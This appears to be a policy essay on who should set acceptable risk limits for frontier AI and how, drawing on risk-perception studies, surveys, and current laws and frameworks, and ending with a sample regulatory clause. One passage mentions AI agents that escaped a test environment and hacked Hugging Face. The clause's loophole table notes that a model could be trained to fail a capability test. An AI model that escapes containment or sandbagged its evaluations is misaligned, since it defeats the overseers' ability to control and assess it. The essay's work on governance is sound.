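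Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) studied such reactions in *How safe is safe enough?* by asking people directly, instead of inferring their tolerance from behaviour as Starr had. They asked 76 people, members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some judged the benefits of each, and others judged the risk of death. Everyone then decided whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity should be. Finally, they rated each risk on nine scales, such as how voluntary it was and how well science understood it.

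Participants wanted more safety in about half of their judgements. The nine scales largely reduced to two factors. "Dread" covered risks that are catastrophic, usually fatal and frightening at a gut level. "Unknown risk" covered those that are new, delayed, involuntary and poorly understood. In later studies, dread also included a lack of control and unfairness, where some people bear the risk and others get the benefit.

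Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online with 75 Americans. The participants ranked the 30 risks in much the same order as the Oregon group had. Their average ratings of cars and nuclear power show how the two differ:

| Scale from 1 to 7 | Motor vehicles | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Controllable by the person at risk | 4.4 | 2.2 |
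| Old and familiar | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Unknown to the people exposed | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Kills many people at once | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Dreaded | 2.6 | 5.3 |

Participants rated nuclear power as riskier overall than cars, although cars kill and injure far more people. But they wanted cars to be roughly five to eight times safer, and nuclear power only about two and a half times safer. Dread therefore helps explain which technologies frighten people, but a committee can't convert a dread rating into a safety limit. Both samples were small.

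People react especially badly when something meant to protect them harms them. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) describes an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff in which participants chose between a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working and one with a 1% chance of not working plus a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Participants chose the first, although it was nearly twice as likely to fail them. An AI system that defends a hospital's network could provoke the same reaction if it switched off vital equipment by mistake, even if it saved many more patients than it killed.

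### Trust in whoever vouches for the system

More disclosure wouldn't give hospital patients any choice about AI-assisted cyberattacks, or any control over them, but it could make the risk less unfamiliar.

Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants believed that science understood the risks of all 30 activities well, including nuclear power. Someone who lives near a reactor may not know how it works but can assume that engineers do. The public can't safely assume the same about frontier AI, because developers keep some of the relevant facts secret and nobody knows the rest. People therefore have to rely on whoever vouches for the system.

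Liu, Wang and Vincent tested how trust affects the acceptance of risk in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. They asked 292 students at a Chinese university to imagine a taxi ride. Some read that the taxi had a human driver of average safety, and others read that it was a driverless car that was equally safe. The students were less willing to accept the risk of the driverless car. Their lower trust in its driving statistically accounted for the difference, but fear and dread did not.

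The students rated their trust in the car, not in a company or regulator, and a correlation of this kind can't prove that low trust was the cause. Still, they were told plainly that the two were equally safe, and they were not equally willing to accept the risk. A committee that publishes a reassuring figure for an AI model should expect the same response unless people have reason to believe the source.

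Many people have not decided whom to trust on AI safety. In June 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government, and 14% chose Anthropic.

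### Surveys on acceptable AI risk

Few surveys ask people how large a risk from AI they would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports one Australian survey of 933 people that did. Of these, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where Noetel puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

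These answers don't imply a single limit. If 94% wanted aviation's standard and only half ruled out a 1% risk, at least 44% wanted aviation's standard without ruling out a 1% risk, even though a 1% risk of death is about the same as the risk from 300,000 flights. Some respondents may have been thinking of everyday AI products when they answered the aviation question. They may also have accepted more risk when a question included a benefit. After an earlier round of the survey, one of its authors wrote in a discussion of *Australians are concerned about AI risks* that they didn't know whether clearer trade-offs would have changed the answers.

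In American surveys, support for limits on AI depends on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on 1,007 likely voters surveyed online in June. Of these, 63% chose a ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Support for some form of federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. It was highest when the standards explicitly covered bioweapons and loss of human control, and the alternative made users solely responsible for illegal use.

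In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This principle sets no numerical limit, and people who agree with it could disagree completely about what counts as control.

Support for independent testing is more consistent:

- In Verasight's survey, 89% supported having the most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment", and 89% wanted companies to publish their safety-test results.
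- In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13% opposed it.
- In a nationally representative Gallup survey of American adults, 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests, 48% the government and 37% each company. People could evidently choose more than one, according to the figures that Vigers and Lall give in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*.

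Verasight's 89% figure probably overstates how settled people's views are. Its published results include only degrees of support and opposition, with no unsure responses, whereas about 16% of respondents in the AI Policy Institute's survey took neither side. Still, the lower of the two support figures is a large majority.

The surveys also show that people don't want companies to set the rules alone. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and only 23% of Noetel's Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. In Britain, CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% backed an independent regulator with enforcement powers. However, Gallup found almost as much support for companies writing rules together (53%) as for the government writing them (54%).

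It is less clear how much people care about any of this. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A committee can reasonably treat these surveys as a mandate for independent testing, but it cannot reasonably derive a figure for acceptable risk from them.

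### How much safer driverless cars must be

Researchers have got closer to a numerical limit for driverless cars, because human driving is a familiar alternative. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people in China, and Liu, Wang and Vincent later repeated the survey with 549 in South Korea. They showed people a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and asked whether each was acceptable, rather than asking how many times safer a driverless car should be. One group judged the risks for human drivers and the other for driverless cars.

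The researchers then plotted the share of people who accepted each risk against how often the harm occurred, and fitted lines to the results. They used these lines to estimate the risk that a given share of people would accept from each kind of car. Averaged over several such shares, the acceptable risk of death was 4.7 times lower for driverless cars in China and 5.5 times lower in South Korea. The acceptable risk of injury was 2.4 times lower in China and 4.0 times lower in South Korea.

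The South Korean answers also show how people's stated limits compare with the risks they live with:

| Yearly risk of death on the road, South Korea | Approximate level |
|---|---|
| Actual risk | 1 in 12,000 |
| Half would accept from human drivers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Half would accept from driverless cars | 1 in 450,000 |

Existing traffic was therefore about eight times too dangerous by the respondents' own standard. People may tolerate the risk because they need to travel, or they may set stricter limits in a survey than they would accept in real life. The existing risk would count as acceptable under Starr's method but intolerable under a survey, so a committee should consider the results of both methods before relying on either.

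The wording of a survey question also affects how safe people say a driverless car must be. Shariff and colleagues asked 873 Americans for the minimum safety at which they would ride in one, and only 11% would ride in a car that was 10% safer than the average driver. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a British survey that used a "competent and careful" driver as the comparison. In that survey, 3.7% would use a driverless car that was slightly less safe than such a driver, 36.8% one that was equally safe, 56.5% one that was slightly safer and about three-quarters one that was much safer.

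Demanding much greater safety can lead to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND researchers Kalra and Groves that allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. The cars would start preventing crashes sooner, and they would improve faster with more driving. A committee that sets a strict limit to reassure the public should therefore publish an estimate of the harm the delay will cause.

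The ratio of four or five could be a starting point for AI systems that take over a job from people. If doctors fatally misjudged one case in 10,000, for example, an AI system that replaced them would have to do so in no more than one in 40,000 to 50,000. The ratio doesn't help set a limit for AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, because there is no human performance to multiply and the attacks provide no useful service.

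### Facts, values and forecasts

People who disagree about whether to release a model may disagree about how dangerous it is, about how much danger is acceptable, or both. Suppose three committee members vote on a model that might help criminals carry out a deadly attack:

| Member | Estimated chance of an attack per year | Highest chance the member would accept | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | Release |
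| Beth | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Refuse |
| Carla | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Release |

Ahmed and Beth disagree only about facts. If the developer showed them its records of failed safeguards, their estimates might move closer together, and they might then vote the same way. Beth and Carla agree on the facts, so no test record could settle their dispute. Ahmed and Carla vote the same way now, but evidence that persuaded Ahmed of Beth's estimate would change Ahmed's vote but not Carla's. A committee that recorded only the votes would miss these differences, so it should ask every member for both numbers.

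Correcting a mistaken belief doesn't always change the safety limit people want. Many drivers demand very safe driverless cars partly because they think they drive better than average. Shariff and colleagues told half of 1,925 people about this common error. On average, they lowered their rating of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They then accepted less skilled human drivers, but did not measurably lower their demands on driverless cars. Something else, such as a dislike of giving up control or distrust of the technology, must have kept those demands high.

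Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are a good test of how much disclosure could achieve. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5%, while the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. Even a committee that trusted these researchers completely would have to choose between the median and a mean about three times as high. The audience at a public event at Harvard University gave a median of about 50%, though people who attend such events are probably more worried than most.

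Secrecy does not seem to be the main cause of the spread in risk estimates, because people with far more access to unpublished evidence than the public also disagree. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google reportedly put the risk at 25% and 10%, and Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, considers it close to zero. Each mainly knew one company's systems, so pooling the evidence might narrow the gap a little. But they disagree mostly about models that don't exist yet and how governments and criminals will respond to them, and no developer has records of that.

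*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests another explanation: some AI experts would worry more about catastrophe if they knew the arguments. In its survey, the experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned. It is equally possible that people who are already worried read more about safety, while those who find the worry implausible don't bother.

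The disagreement over catastrophe is largely factual, but disclosure couldn't resolve most of it. Disclosure would help much more with narrower questions, such as how often an existing model's safeguards fail. A committee would do well to seek agreement on those questions first, and to set a limit on the risk of catastrophe without waiting for the experts to agree.

### Who could decide

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that private companies must not decide alone what is "safe enough". It calls for governments, academics and civil society to set thresholds together, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and points out that drug and food companies can't be the sole judges of their own products. The paper makes a good case for including more people, but it leaves open who decides when they disagree.

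Expert panels are best at estimating risk and judging whether compliance with a limit can be measured. They can also study secret evidence under confidentiality agreements. But knowing how a model works doesn't qualify anyone to decide how many deaths its benefits are worth. Cole and Withey reviewed psychologists' and social scientists' research on perceived risk in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* (1981), and were not persuaded that analysts could use its methods to identify a socially acceptable level of risk.

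**Citizens' assemblies** are better suited to that choice. Organisers select ordinary people by lottery, usually so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence over several days and make a recommendation. They need a briefing that people on different sides accept as fair. It must give ranges instead of single estimates and show clearly who gains and who is at risk.

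The British government has used a similar approach for driverless cars. By law, they must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, but consultation showed that people understood this phrase poorly and that it lacked a clear definition. The government therefore commissioned structured discussions with members of the public. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* reports the results. A committee on AI could likewise ask an assembly to discuss a draft limit before it becomes a rule, since a phrase such as "effective human control" would probably need as much explaining as "careful and competent".

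A cheaper option is to brief a large sample of people and then survey them. Researchers at the University of Maryland give respondents a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal, after experts from both sides have reviewed the material. After reading such material, 74% of American respondents favoured working towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. This method reaches far more people than an assembly, but respondents can't question the experts or each other.

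Public consultation on a draft number is a good way to find mistakes. A hospital might notice that the committee had left out deaths from delayed operations, and a security firm might know that the committee's estimate of attacks was out of date. They need to see the number, the formula and every assumption behind it to find such mistakes. The responses are a poor guide to public opinion, though, because companies and campaign groups have more time and reason to reply than most people.

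Legislatures can make a limit binding, and voters can remove the lawmakers who set it. Lawmakers need a few worked-out options, with the cost of each and the groups that would gain or lose. They may still avoid the hardest part, which is setting an acceptable probability of catastrophe. California's legislature defined a catastrophe in deaths and dollars but set no such probability. Voters who rank AI low among their concerns put little pressure on lawmakers to be more exact.

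These methods work best together. An expert panel could estimate the risks, an assembly could recommend how much risk to accept, and the committee could publish a draft limit for comment before the legislature votes. Only the panel would need to see secret evidence, so the assembly would depend heavily on the panel's summary. The assembly should therefore be able to choose some of the experts and ask an independent auditor what the summary leaves out.

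### Fair procedure and consent

People will probably never agree on how to weigh a small chance of disaster against large benefits. Some therefore argue that they only need to agree on a fair procedure. If everyone affected can be heard, the decision-makers give their reasons, and the decision can be reversed later, then people who lose the argument still have reason to accept the result, as voters do when their party loses an election.

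One objection is that people who bear a hidden risk have not consented to it. A surgical patient may not understand the anaesthetic, but the doctor explains the main risks and the patient can refuse the operation. Patients can't refuse the risk of an AI-assisted cyberattack on their hospital, and may not know that it exists.

Requiring every individual's consent to public risks is too strict, because one person could then block a power station, a vaccine factory or a model that finds security flaws in hospital software. Blocking them also exposes people to risks without their consent, such as attacks through flaws the model would have found. Societies therefore let representatives consent on everyone's behalf.

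Representatives can agree to a limit on the public's behalf only if they know roughly what they are agreeing to, so secrecy weakens the case for relying on a fair procedure. Suppose an assembly accepts a model after its developer reports that the yearly chance of a deadly attack is "low", while the developer's private estimate is between one in 50 and one in 5,000. The assembly may have followed every rule, but its members might have refused the model if they had known the estimate. A fair procedure requires the developer to disclose any fact that could reasonably change the decision, but it doesn't require full openness.

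Some people at risk would still have no representative. A country of 70 million has less than 1% of the world's population, yet a model released there could help someone attack a hospital anywhere. Future generations can't vote. The committee can't obtain these people's consent, but it can count harm to them in full when it calculates whether a model meets the limit. It can also invite other governments to comment on the draft, and set a stricter limit for irreversible harms.

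## Writing the limit into rules and revising it

After the public has accepted a limit, someone has to write it into a rule and decide who may change it. By December 2026, governments and companies had agreed on several sets of rules for frontier AI. Most still let each developer choose how much risk is acceptable, and none of those in force sets an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

### Who chooses the level

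At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets its own thresholds but should take advice from its home government "as appropriate" and explain how it decided. Each company also commits not to develop or deploy a model if it can't bring the model's risk below its thresholds. The commitments are voluntary and contain no figures.

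The sixteen companies were due to publish their safety frameworks by February 2025. That December, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that only twelve companies had published one, so at least four of the sixteen were late. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's announcement. Outsiders could have compared each company's thresholds with the shared ones, but the laws that followed still let companies choose their own.

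The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of models above the 10²⁵-operation threshold to assess and reduce systemic risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs the code divides each risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then has to justify why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

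The code doesn't define "acceptable", and a developer can express its risk estimate as a single word, such as "moderate". One of the code's examples of a numerical estimate is a grid of probabilities and damage in euros, with the letters X and Y in place of figures.

Signing the code is optional. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter article on the Act, counts 29 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign at all. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, order safeguards, and have a model restricted or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*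 (2026). The Commission plans to try technical discussions with companies before it uses these powers. It could in principle find a company's safety limit too loose, although the code contains no figure to compare it with.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets figures for what counts as a catastrophe and which companies it covers, but lets those companies decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. Developers with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework with their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, and follow it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, but the Act gives no official the power to block a release.

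New York's RAISE Act follows California's model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has adopted a similar approach, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

The American federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that it focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls", including some to monitor what models can do. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, adds that it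 covers oversight by company boards.

The accord is voluntary. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote Trump as saying of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other." That would be hard while the companies keep their test records private. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Good audits would still help, since they could show whether a company was keeping to its own limit, but they wouldn't make a lax limit stricter.

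Some members of Congress want a federal regulator that could block dangerous AI models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create such a regulator in the Commerce Department and preserve stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

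A regulator's power to block models is valuable, but it doesn't set a limit. Unless the regulator publishes one in advance, developers can't plan for it, and the public can't tell whether the regulator treated similar models alike.

Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements and put "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds" first. Others include the lack of any legal right to test models, compulsory incident reporting or power to halt deployment. The order makes sense, because an official with the power to halt a model still has to know when to use it. The MPs want the government, which answers to Parliament, to decide which risks society accepts, with research institutions informing the decision. AISI can't make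 that decision because it is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript of the exchange, in which Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, asked about companies that use AI to improve AI. Burnham replied by reading from a letter in which AISI reported evidence that this was speeding up development. Enforcing Burnham's principle as a limit would require a definition of control and a test for it.

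| Instrument | Who chooses the acceptable level | Figures | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Each company, with advice from governments | None | Voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice | Each company, subject to the Commission's powers | 10²⁵ operations, for which models it covers | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
| California's SB 53 | Each company | 10²⁶ operations; 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion; no probability | In force |
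| New York's RAISE Act | Each company | Similar to California's | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Each company | None reported | Voluntary |
| Bills in Congress | A regulator could overrule the company | None reported for acceptable risk | Not law |
| British law | Nobody yet | None | MPs have recommended legislation |

### What technical standards leave open

Lawmakers often leave details to technical standards, but the main international standards on managing AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, describe a procedure and do not set an acceptable level of risk. An organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, looks for risks, estimates them, compares them with the criteria and reduces any that are too high. It could follow every step using criteria that nobody else would accept.

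Medical devices, an older industry, have a similar standard. ISO 14971 requires each manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the level. This works reasonably well because outside bodies check the riskier devices before sale and can compare a new pacemaker with decades of records from earlier ones. Most frontier models have neither an outside check before release nor decades of records from earlier systems.

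European standards don't supply a number for them either. The two main European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, have been drafting standards for what the AI Act calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act requires developers of those systems to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", again without a figure. Until a European standard exists for general-purpose models, their developers can rely on the Code of Practice, which leaves them to decide how much risk is acceptable.

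### How the companies' own limits score

Most of these rules depend on what companies write in their safety frameworks, so the quality of the frameworks matters. In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they gave quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

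Anthropic came top with 34% and Cohere bottom with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion:

| Area | Median company | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

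All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. The signatories in Seoul had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but nobody can do that when a threshold is worded this way.

The gap between the two columns is largest for governance. Companies could close much of it quickly by appointing a risk officer or setting up an audit committee, as some rivals have. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. But no developer has yet set a good example in analysing and evaluating risks, which includes stating a risk tolerance, so even a company that copied its rivals' best work there would score only 39%.

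The scores have limits. The criteria follow a risk management scheme that SaferAI's staff had helped to write, and another organisation might have weighted them differently. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, so a company that openly accepted a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe could score well on risk tolerance. A company may also act more or less carefully than its framework promises, and some frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since they were scored.

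These objections are good reasons not to care whether a company scored 18% or 22%. But they don't account for the results on risk tolerance, where all twelve companies had the same fault and readers can check the quotations.

### The case for flexible limits

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues defend California's approach, SB 53. They argue that lawmakers who act before they have good evidence may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may suffer serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management because they have much of the necessary expertise, but it also makes them disclose evidence and lets government bodies check their claims. Lawmakers can then use that evidence to write better rules.

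A strong reason to let companies choose the tests is that they can replace an outdated one in weeks, whereas a legislature may take years. A legislature that fixed a limit in 2024 might have chosen a score on a written biology test, which would be of little use for today's models.

A fixed limit can also discourage further effort. If the law allows safeguards to let through 1% of harmful requests, a company at 0.9% has no legal reason to improve, even if it could cheaply reach 0.1%. Britain avoids this problem for nuclear plants by requiring that risks be kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

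The case against self-set limits is that a company that wants to release a model may talk itself into accepting the risk. The EU code requires companies to define their criteria beforehand, but they can revise their frameworks at any time if they record how and why, and the code's rules on revisions contain no waiting period before the next release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is therefore too optimistic when it argues that the code prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

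Enforcing a company's own promises can also reward vague ones. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that completes more than 20% of a named hacking test, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures" if the risk becomes severe. Both then release models that complete 25%. The state can fine only the company that made the clear promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found many similarly vague phrases and adds that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

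The fines also differ in size. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, California's $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum is $300 million, or 3%. In California, the publicity would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

Lawmakers can resolve much of the disagreement by separating the level of acceptable risk from the method of showing that a model meets it. The arguments for flexibility mainly concern tests and safeguards, which go out of date quickly. The number of deaths that society will accept need not change with each new model. British nuclear regulators still use the individual risk levels that HSE published in 1992, although the engineering has changed since then. A public body could likewise set the level for AI and let developers choose how to meet it.

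The main difficulty is that developers would regain much of their freedom when they convert the level into test results. The cyber estimates showed that changing a few assumptions can greatly alter the result of such a conversion. A regulator would therefore have to approve the conversion too, or set the capability threshold itself.

### How to stop a limit from slipping

Samwald and colleagues want the safety margin to allow for abilities the model gains after testing, abilities the testers failed to bring out, and users who get around the safeguards. They leave the size of the margin to the developer.

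For example, a regulator might want to restrict any model that can complete 40% of the tasks on a hacking test. A new model completes 28%. In the past, better tools have raised such scores by as much as 8 percentage points, and updates between tests have raised them by as much as 6. If both gains were that large again, the model would reach 42%. A margin of 14 points below the 40% limit puts the trigger at 26%, so the regulator would restrict the model now.

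It is safer to add the 8 and the 6, because better tools and updates both raise the score and an attacker can wait until both are available. Treating the two figures as independent errors would combine them as √(8² + 6²), which is 10. The trigger would then be 30%, and the model would pass, but that formula suits random errors that sometimes cancel out. The rule should state which method applies, because otherwise a developer can pick the one that lets its model through. The figures can come from records of how far earlier tests fell short.

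Someone also has to declare that a model has crossed the limit, which can take weeks, as it did with OpenAI's Astra. If the model counts as safe in the meantime, its developer benefits from slow testing. If it counts as over the limit until someone shows otherwise, the developer will want quick and convincing tests, though some harmless models will be delayed.

The EU code encourages companies to assign risk monitoring to an executive who isn't also responsible for research or products. In SaferAI's scoring, the median mark for having an executive risk officer was zero, and it was often unclear who could veto a decision. Such an executive could warn of problems early but would still work for the company, so a regulator with access to the evidence would be a better final judge.

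Incident reports can show that a limit is too loose. The EU code gives a company two days to report that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

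The European deadlines start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. After an attack on a hospital, the company may never find out, because investigators often can't tell which model the attackers used. To help companies find more of these cases, the code has them search police reports, news and social media, and give outsiders a way to report incidents.

A rule can also state in advance how many incidents are too many. Suppose a regulator approved a model on the assumption that it would contribute to two serious breaches a year on average. If incidents are independent and the assumption is right, there will be three or more breaches in about one year in three, but six or more in only about one year in 60. The rule could therefore tighten access automatically after the sixth breach in a year. The regulator would then investigate whether the model had become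 more dangerous or the company had become better at spotting breaches. If better detection is the explanation, the regulator should restore access quickly, because otherwise companies that look harder for incidents would be the first to suffer.

Limits sometimes need loosening. If hospitals improve their defences, a model that was too dangerous in 2026 may be acceptable in 2028. But a company can also loosen a limit because its next model is about to cross it, so outsiders need a way to tell the difference. SaferAI's researchers found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

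The existing rules require companies to give reasons for changes. Companies promised in Seoul to explain changes publicly, SB 53 requires a published justification within 30 days of a material change, and the EU code requires a log of what changed and why. But companies can give these reasons after the change takes effect. Under the EU code, a company could loosen a tier on Monday, release a model on Tuesday, and send the Commission's AI Office its revised framework the following Monday, though it would normally have to send a report on the model itself by the release. The public might never see the reasons, because companies have to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

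A better rule would let a company tighten its limit immediately but require it to publish its reasons before loosening the limit. Each explanation should also compare the new limit with the original one, because small changes add up. A company that loosens its limit by 10% a year will have loosened it by 61% after five years.

### A sample clause

The committee on hospital cyberattacks could put these parts together in a clause like this:

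> A developer may not let anyone inside or outside the company use a model that has taken over the regulator's test hospital network in any of 100 runs, except under access conditions that the regulator has approved in writing. The regulator chooses the testers, tools and computing budget, and announces the result within 14 days. A model counts as over the limit until the regulator announces that it has passed. The regulator must repeat the test every six months, after any change to the model or its tools, and after any attack on a hospital involving the model. The regulator may tighten this clause at once, but may loosen it only 60 days after publishing its reasons and an estimate of the extra harm.

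If a model fails in all 100 runs, the rule of three supports the claim that it succeeds less than about 3% of the time. With Anterola and colleagues' inputs for attacks on large companies, a 3% success rate means $900 million of added damage a year. The committee can therefore at least tell the public roughly how much harm such a limit would allow, though it would need separate figures for hospitals and for deaths.

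The test is affordable. AISI reported a median cost of $168 a run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 100 runs at that price would cost about $17,000. The test is also strict, because a model that succeeds in only 1% of runs would fail it 63% of the time.

Before adopting the clause, the committee should read it as a developer's lawyer would. These are some of the ways round it:

| What a developer could do | Possible repair |
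|---|---|
| Train the model to fail on the test network | Build a new network for each test, and let testers train the model further |
| Sell two models that can complete the attack only together | Test each model alongside the developer's other products |
| Make many small changes and call each one trivial | Run a quick test after every change, and the full test if the score moves |
| Publish the weights after passing, so that others can improve the model | Test downloadable models after further training, with a larger margin |
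| Persuade the regulator to adopt a harder test network | Treat a harder test as a loosening, with published reasons and a 60-day wait |

The last of these is easy to miss because the wording of the clause stays the same. A model that takes over the present network in 5% of runs has a 0.6% chance of never succeeding in 100 runs. If a harder network cuts its success rate to 0.5%, that chance rises to 61%. The regulator may have good reasons to change the network, such as improved defences in real hospitals, but it should have to state them.

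The clause is also too strict in that nobody could run a model to prepare it for the test. A model counts as over the limit until it passes, and "anyone" includes the developer's own staff. The committee would have to exempt work in an isolated environment. But the agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 had escaped from a test environment, and a company might keep a model "in testing" for months while its staff used it for ordinary work. The exemption should apply only to tests and safety work in environments that an auditor has inspected.

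The 14-day deadline could also keep harmless models off the market if the regulator has too few testers to meet it. Companies would then press ministers to approve those models without a test. A legislature that passes the clause has to pay for enough testers, or the regulator will end up routinely granting exceptions.

Redrafting the clause would not bring foreign developers fully under it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that firms based in the United States and China build most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. A British regulator could keep such a model off the British market, but an attacker in another country could still use it against a British hospital. The MPs have asked for evidence on Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency.
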